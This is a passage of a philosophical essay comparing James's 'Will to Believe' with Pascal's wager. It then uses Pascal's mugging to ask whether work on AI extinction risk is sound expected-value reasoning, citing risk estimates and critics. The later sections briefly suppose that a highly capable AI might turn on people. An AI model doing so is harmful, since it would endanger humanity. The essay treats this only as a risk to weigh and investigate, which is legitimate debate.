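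The last and most important difference is that James's believer has to follow the evidence if it clearly favors one side. Pascal thought that reason could not decide about God, but his formula doesn't depend on this. A believer who met a powerful argument for atheism could still fall back on the infinite prize, and Jordan compares this use of the wager to a trump card.

Even so, James uses a lot of the gambling language he had made fun of. The sceptic, he says, is "actively playing his stake as much as the believer is" and is "backing the field against the religious hypothesis". James does not want to lose his "sole chance in life of getting upon the winning side". Jordan thinks James probably gave his own argument much the same status as Pascal's, but he bases this on the "regular clincher" sentence, which is weaker evidence than he supposes.

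Wernham (1987) goes further in *James's Will-To-Believe Doctrine*. On his reading, James held that it is foolish not to believe in God, which would make belief a matter of prudence, and the best version of the doctrine recommends gambling that God exists. Wernham says that James never separated gambling on a claim from believing it. The two differ, since a person can bet on a horse without believing that it will win. James does treat them as the same, because he measures belief by willingness to act. But Wernham's "foolish" fits badly with James's remark that we may wait if we will.

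Brown rejects the gambling interpretation. He reads James as holding that the main benefit of faith is what James elsewhere called the "strenuous mood", which comes only from actual conviction about the world. Since that conviction can't be acquired at will, nobody can set out to get the benefit by calculating. Jackman, in *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe*, also denies that James was simply adding up benefits, and reads him as attacking Clifford's view of what the pursuit of truth requires.

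The arithmetic suggests that each side is right about part of the lecture. The argument from truth and error is not a wager in Pascal's sense, since the only prize is being right, but it cannot justify belief at a probability below 0.5. The vital good can. Let V be the value of that good, which a believer receives if religion is true. The expected value of believing is then

p × (R + V) − (1 − p) × W

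With R = 1 and W = 9, belief needs a probability of 0.9 without the vital good V. If V is 90, it needs only about 0.09. If V is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, and James's argument becomes Pascal's. James can therefore either leave the vital good out and defend only beliefs that are at least as likely as not, or count it and accept that he is offering a wager with a smaller prize.

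Jordan suggests another difference, classing the wager as an argument whose benefits depend on the belief being true and James's as one whose benefits come either way. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James did list benefits that an atheist could admit, such as zest for life and a feeling of safety. But in the lecture he says that the sceptic loses the good "if it be true", so the benefit there depends on the belief being true, as it does in Pascal's wager.

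### What a dead hypothesis proves

James admits that feeling and social pressure kill most dead hypotheses, which makes the dead-option objection much less damaging to the wager. He recalls a leading biologist who told him that scientists ought to band together to suppress telepathy even if it were true, because it would upset the uniformity of nature. If fashion and professional interest can kill a hypothesis, the fact that it is dead for you is no evidence that it is false. Catholicism, for example, might be dead for one of James's listeners only because he grew up in Massachusetts.

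So the objection explains why the wager fails to persuade some people, without showing that they are right to be unmoved. Citing Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, Paul Saka makes a related point in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, that even if the wager cannot persuade anyone, it might still correctly assess which position is better to be in. Pascal also meant the use of holy water to help people believe a hypothesis that was dead to them.

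A defender of the wager can also argue that if willingness to act is the measure of liveness, then someone who maximises expected utility should find any hypothesis live that has a positive probability and a large enough prize. For such a person, a hypothesis that promises infinite happiness is dead only if its probability is zero. James's listeners presumably wouldn't have given the Mahdi hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, yet they had no inclination to act on it. Either they were irrational or it is a mistake to let a huge prize make up for a tiny probability, and James never says which.

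His critics have mostly raised the opposite objection, that liveness restricts too little what people may believe. The philosopher John Hick called the argument "an unrestricted license for wishful thinking". Hick summarises it as allowing anyone who wants to to stake his life on God's existence, and Schlecht (1997), in *Re-reading 'The Will to Believe'*, treats this summary as typical of a century of readers. Jordan replies that the licence is restricted, because it covers only genuine options that the evidence leaves open. Brown's emphasis on existing leanings supplies a second reply, since it rules out using the argument to adopt whatever belief would be pleasant.

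These replies deal with the word "unrestricted", but Hick had another complaint. He observed that James's only reason for ignoring the Mahdi's letter was that it was not live for him. This is an accident of James's upbringing and has no bearing on whether the Mahdi was telling the truth. If he was, James could never find out by his own method. Brown's reply makes this problem worse, because the more firmly James limits the right to believe to what people already lean towards, the more he leaves them with the prejudices they started with.

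Richard Gale objects on moral grounds. He argues that a responsible person needs good reasons for each of her beliefs, so someone who induces an unsupported belief in herself damages her own standing as a person. Jordan answers with a story in which powerful aliens abduct Clifford and threaten to destroy humankind unless he comes to believe something for which he has no adequate evidence. The aliens give him pills that each produce the belief for 24 hours. Clifford would do no wrong by taking one, so the duty to follow the evidence can give way to other duties. That seems right, but it defends Pascal better than it defends James. The pills would work just as well on a dead hypothesis, and the size of the stakes justifies taking them.

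Allen Wood argues that James's complaint about Clifford also applies to James. James called it irrational to follow a rule that would "absolutely prevent me from acknowledging certain kinds of truth". Wood points out that any rule restricting belief might shut us off from some truths, including James's own rule about genuine options. Jordan replies that James had in mind two definite kinds of truth, the dependent and the restricted, rather than that abstract possibility, and that Clifford's rule blocks both. This reply defends James in the case of friendship, but not in the case of the Mahdi, if the evidence for the Mahdi comes only to those who first confess him. That would be a restricted truth, and since James says the freedom to believe covers only living options, his own rule gives his listeners no way to reach it.

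### Live hypotheses and the many gods

Jordan also uses liveness to defend Pascal against the many-gods objection, which Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, says most people probably regard as decisive. Diderot's remark about the imam contains the whole difficulty. Saka sets it out in a table, in which −∞ stands for infinite punishment:

| | Yahweh exists | Allah exists |
|---|---|---|
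| Worship Yahweh | ∞ | −∞ |
| Worship Allah | −∞ | ∞ |

If both gods have a positive probability, each row contains an infinite gain and an infinite loss, so the expected utilities are undefined and the calculation cannot rank the options.

Jordan argues that a wagerer needs to weigh only live hypotheses. If so, the wagerer can ignore gods that are merely logically possible. If Catholicism and unbelief are the only live hypotheses, he can leave out the second god and use Pascal's original table. If two religions are live, he still has to choose between them, but he can ignore the Perverse Master and any other deity philosophers have made up.

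Some defenders say this was Pascal's own situation, since Catholicism and agnosticism were the only possibilities for the French of his day. Saka replies that the French had learned of Islam from the Crusades, of Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, and of other religions from the discovery of the Americas. They had also fought several wars with Protestants. He thinks excusing them for dismissing all of these without consideration amounts to endorsing prejudice.

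A follower of James could answer that knowing about a religion doesn't make it a live option. James's listeners had heard of the Mahdi, but believing in him was not a live option for them. This answer works fairly well for the gods of Mexico, but poorly for Protestantism, which was a real possibility for many people in seventeenth-century France. Anyone who gives it also concedes Saka's main point, that the wagerer leaves these religions out because they don't appeal to him.

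That is hard to reconcile with the wager's arithmetic, in which even a tiny probability counts. Saka cites Roy Sorensen's reply that, with stakes this high, it is irrational to ignore options one admits are possible. If a chance of one in a billion is enough to include Pascal's God in the table, it should be enough to include the Mahdi. Jordan could require live hypotheses to have some evidence behind them, and in the encyclopedia he does say that a hypothesis is live only for someone who lacks compelling evidence against it. But few people have compelling evidence against every foreign religion, so he still has to rely on what he calls "intuitive appeal" to exclude them.

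Evidence would be a better way than appeal to decide which religions the wager should include. According to Jackson, Pascal himself argued for Christianity before he presented the wager, and he thought these arguments left it as the only live religion. The choice in the wager is then only between Christianity and unbelief. But the wager now depends on those earlier arguments, and a reader who finds them weak has to consider other gods again.

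Other defenders don't try to choose a religion and argue only that the wager shows one should believe in some god. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the rival sources of infinite reward need not be gods, and might be "supreme pleasure machines" that work whatever a person believes. Saka gives the example of a form of Buddhism without a god, in which a person reaches nirvana only by clearing the mind of thoughts and desires. Filling the mind with belief in God would prevent this.

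Diderot's imam can also use Jordan's rule. If Islam and unbelief are live options for him and Catholicism is dead, his decision table favors Islam for the same reason that Pascal's favors Catholicism for a Frenchman. James could accept this result. He claimed only a right to believe, and he ended by asking people on different sides to respect one another's "mental freedom", whereas Pascal was trying to bring his reader into one particular church.

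## Pascal's mugging and the case for working on AI risk

Many of the wager's difficulties come from its infinite prize. Pascal's mugging is a similar thought experiment with a finite prize. A stranger promises a huge payoff in return for money, and anyone who maximises expected utility seems obliged to pay him, however unlikely he is to keep his promise. Some critics say that people who work on AI risk have fallen for an argument of this kind.

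### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers: 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high.

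Yudkowsky explains why the mugger's threat may not be improbable enough to make up for its size. In formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis has a lower probability if the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so the mugger can add an arrow and vastly increase the stakes while barely lowering the probability of his story.

A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives has an expected value of 10³⁰ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives, or ten billion. That is more than the number of people alive, so someone who simply maximises expected lives saved should prefer this chance to the certain rescue of everyone on Earth.

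In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one in a thousand chance that the man would come back with ten times the money, and a much lower chance that he would bring 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims magical powers, and Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that he has them and would use them to keep any promise at all. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. At Pascal's probability, the expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

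Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to assign the same probability to every promise. He had sensibly doubted the larger sum of money more than the smaller one. If he had continued to do so, treating a reward ten times as large as ten times less likely, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising his offer. Some people propose this penalty, arguing that very few people can ever be in a position to affect 10³⁰ others. It works, but it needs a better justification than that it stops the mugging, and simplicity alone doesn't provide one.

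Bostrom's Pascal tries blaming infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Finite payoffs also weaken the many-gods objection. Yudkowsky thought that rival gods easily dispose of the original wager because their infinite rewards cancel out (though infinity minus infinity is undefined). Finite payoffs cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the stranger might just as well kill the people because you paid him. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, which is enough when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake.

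### Which of James's objections still applies

The Mahdi's letter in James's lecture has almost the same form as the mugger's offer, since in both a stranger promises a vast reward for a small sacrifice. But the Mahdi asks people to profess faith in him and offers an infinite reward, while the mugger asks for a wallet and has to promise a finite reward large enough to outweigh your doubts.

The reward objection therefore doesn't carry over. A deity might care why someone came to believe, but a mugger with magical powers can pay you whether you acted from love or greed. Likewise, if a safety test stops a dangerous AI system, people survive even if the engineer who designed the test only wanted a promotion. Her motives may affect how well she chooses her projects, and so her chance of success, but not the value of success.

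The dead-option objection fits the mugging better. Yudkowsky expects that "you or I" would laugh the mugger off, just as James's listeners would have laughed off the Mahdi. But Yudkowsky was wondering how to build an AI that reasons by calculating probabilities, and such a machine would not have this reaction to guide it. He wrote that he might have an answer if he could "formalize whichever internal criterion" made him want to refuse. James's idea of a live hypothesis names that criterion and describes why people keep their five dollars, but it gives no rule for when they should.

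The programmer Bram Cohen, in *pascals mugging and ai safety*, gives a reason for refusing to pay the mugger. If everyone paid, con artists claiming to be aliens would soon take all of the planet's resources. Cohen would tell the mugger that he is willing in principle to help a stranded alien, but that he needs some evidence first because money given to an impostor would not be available for a real one. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends similar caution. It says that before being swayed by a huge expected value, one should be confident of a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, and should look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is at least as high. The last check applies the many-gods objection, since there are always other people who might need your five dollars.

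### Ignoring very small probabilities

The general rule closest to James's objection is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Unlike liveness, the threshold could be the same for everyone, wherever they grew up. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests that very small probabilities may violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, which would be a principled reason to ignore them. But it concedes that the exact threshold remains somewhat arbitrary.

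The threshold has to be low, because people sensibly prepare for unlikely dangers. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet pilots plan for a failure before each take-off. A threshold of one in a million would allow most such precautions and would easily exclude Bostrom's mugger.

The main difficulty is that a large risk can be divided into small ones that each fall below the threshold. If crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, then with a threshold of one in 100,000 you would never have a reason to look. But if you cross once a day for fifty years, your risk of at least one serious injury is about 14%. Similarly, a 1% risk of extinction per century is about one in 5 billion per minute, so someone who considered each minute separately would never act on it.

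The obvious repair is to apply the threshold to a whole policy, such as never looking before crossing. This works well for crossing the road, but somebody still has to decide which acts belong together. Although a person's own crossings clearly do, it is less clear whether my work belongs with that of ten thousand strangers who have the same aim. Whether I should work or stay at home under the rule may depend on the answer.

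Another repair is to consider where a probability comes from. In a close election with ten million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote may be around one in ten million, but that figure is based on models and past elections. Astronomers might similarly have good statistical grounds for saying that a new telescope has a one in a trillion chance of preventing an extinction. Bostrom's Pascal makes up his one in 10 quadrillion, and no one could tell if he were wrong by a factor of a million. This seems a better way to separate the two kinds of case than the size of the probability alone, though many estimates fall in between, based on some evidence and a lot of judgement.

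*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a case in that middle ground. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal's to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magic. If enough people might live in the future, even the choice of whether to buy a stranger a drink can seem to have enormous expected value.

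### Is AI safety work a mugging?

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow compares worry about AI to Pascal's wager. He had shared a stage with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, who kept insisting that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow asks how anyone would know that this bet had been lost, given that people have already spent $1.4 trillion without producing a machine god. That is a fair question for investors, but the money he counts went into building AI, so it doesn't measure the cost of the precautions Bengio was recommending.

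Philosophy Now's *Pascals Artificial Intelligence Wager* accepts the comparison and uses it to discuss whether AI is too dangerous to create. On this view, any probability of an infinite loss outweighs a finite gain, provided that the risk is plausible enough to consider. A black hole from a particle collider may fail that test, while AI could pass it. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on where the plausibility threshold is set, since a risk just above it outweighs every finite benefit and one just below it is ignored.

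Most people who defend work on AI risk don't need to appeal to infinite losses, because they don't think the probability of disaster is tiny. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a sceptical essay, reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) cites a figure of 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, though this is the chance of something bad happening, not specifically extinction. Even 1%, which is about the share of Americans in prison or jail, is large enough to take seriously without exotic mathematics.

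Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, relies on even weaker premises. He argues that there is at least a 1% chance that people will develop artificial superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that AI calls for urgent investigation and precautions, since we should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind. His 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance of extinction could be lower. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the combined risk would be one in a thousand, still far above any threshold that would exclude the mugger.

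Chappell says he often can't tell whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. The charge of Pascalian reasoning conflates these two positions. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the first in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous". That is a claim about what will happen, so more evidence could show whether he is right.

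### The chance of making a difference

A high probability of disaster is not enough to answer the charge that working on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is one chance in "a bajillion" that he can do it, and he points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. He adds that this can't be a mugging, because the probability of hell is 50%. It plainly is one, because the relevant probability is the chance that giving him your wallet changes the outcome.

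In symbols, let N be the number of lives at stake, p₀ the probability of disaster if you do nothing and p₁ the probability if you act. The expected number of lives your act saves is

(p₀ − p₁) × N

A high p₀ leaves room for a large difference but doesn't guarantee one. Taking N as the eight billion people now alive, the formula gives these results:

| Reduction in the risk | Expected lives saved |
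|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | less than one ten-billionth |

The first row is close to a calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, the effort would surely be worthwhile. The last row shows that a chance as small as the mugger's is worthless if only living people count. The same chance matters a great deal if N includes 10³⁰ people who might live in the future. So the accusation of Pascalian reasoning is strongest against those who say that almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else because the future is so large. The accusation also gets stronger as the risk of extinction rises, because a species that is likely to die out soon is less likely to have 10³⁰ descendants.

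Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough, because the situation is unsettled and his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is encouraging but weak, since the same chain links people to those leaders on every other subject too. A participant in another online discussion estimated that someone working on AI safety reduces the risk by at most about 50 in a million, which is the second row of the table, and considered this too small to devote a career to. Someone else replied that few people would call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the ticket was good value. They disagree partly about how much of one's life to stake on a long shot, and a better estimate of the risk would not resolve that.

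Commenters on Thornley's essay pointed out that small acts add up. If 10,000 people together reduce the risk from 20% to 19%, each contributes one in a million on average. If they all followed a rule of ignoring chances that small, they would lose the whole percentage point. This is the slicing problem again, and it seems to rule out any simple threshold at that level. The average can mislead, however, because the ten-thousandth person may contribute much less than the first.

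Another commenter pointed out that many arguments about AI concern what governments should do. If the danger is high, a government that can pass laws and sign treaties probably has a substantial chance of reducing it, so "the risk is high" is a reasonable reply to someone who calls regulation a mugging, but a poor one to a student choosing a career. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research for AI safety after winning a Fields Medal, accepts that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematicians' theories, but still wants all the help he can get.

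An intervention may also raise the risk. People in the field suspect some of one another's projects of doing this, but disagree about which ones. If a project has a 3 in a million chance of preventing disaster and a 2 in a million chance of causing it, the net benefit is one in a million, and a small error in either estimate could make the project harmful on balance. Thornley agreed that both chances should count. This resembles the problem of gods who punish believers, except that people can study how a policy or research project is likely to go wrong, which they can't do with the Perverse Master.

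### Do James's tests apply?

Whether James's lecture offers people who worry about AI a better defence than Pascal's depends partly on how their choice is described. James allowed belief to run ahead of the evidence when the option is genuine, and a genuine option must be forced. The choice of whether to work on AI risk is forced, because someone who waits for certainty is not working on it in the meantime. But if the choice is between working on AI risk and working on malaria, it isn't forced, because one can do neither or divide one's time.

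Extinction would be momentous because nobody could undo it, but a career choice is often less so. A programmer who tries AI safety for a year and then leaves has lost only time, like the chemist in James's lecture. Her option could therefore be trivial by James's definition, even though the danger she worked on was not. A government deciding whether to allow an irreversible step in AI development much more plausibly faces a momentous option.

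More importantly, James defends a right to believe, whereas setting priorities doesn't require belief. A homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% can work to reduce it while thinking that disaster probably won't happen, and doesn't need feeling to settle a question the evidence leaves open. Jackman points out that a purely prudential argument needn't be limited to cases where the evidence is open. The argument for AI safety work is prudential in this sense, so it doesn't depend on the right to believe that James defends.

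Evidence can also improve the estimates, which makes it hard to claim that the intellect has reached its limit. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that in 2022 he expected larger language models to stop failing at simple sums about trophies on a table, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. The next model could do the sums, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI was about to stop improving. They are much weaker evidence about whether a highly capable AI would turn on people, but researchers can investigate that too.

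James's argument is more useful for a narrower belief, that AI companies can cooperate. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to pace their progress, and Ronacher notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted the same. Such a slowdown depends partly on each company expecting the others to keep to it, as with the passengers in James's train robbery. A company that slows down alone may just lose its lead. Such trust can help produce an agreement, but it can't change how dangerous AI itself is.

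By late 2026, AI catastrophe had become a live hypothesis for many people who had ignored it before. Gowers describes this change with unusual frankness. He had long worried more about climate change, and part of him resisted thinking about AI because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. He wondered whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe the risk was 30% and did little about it. His resistance is close to what James meant when he claimed that feeling kills hypotheses before the intellect has examined them, and it is a good reason not to treat one's own disbelief as evidence that the danger is unreal.

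By the same reasoning, a danger's coming to feel real is no evidence for it either. Gowers joined a scientific panel and began to read the arguments, and the case for the danger has to rest on those arguments. The developers' alarm is better evidence than a general change of mood if it comes from what they have seen in their own systems, but outsiders have to allow for other motives. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests that established companies could use talk of extinction to get regulations that they can afford and new competitors can't. Neither that suspicion nor the developers' fear shows whether they are right.
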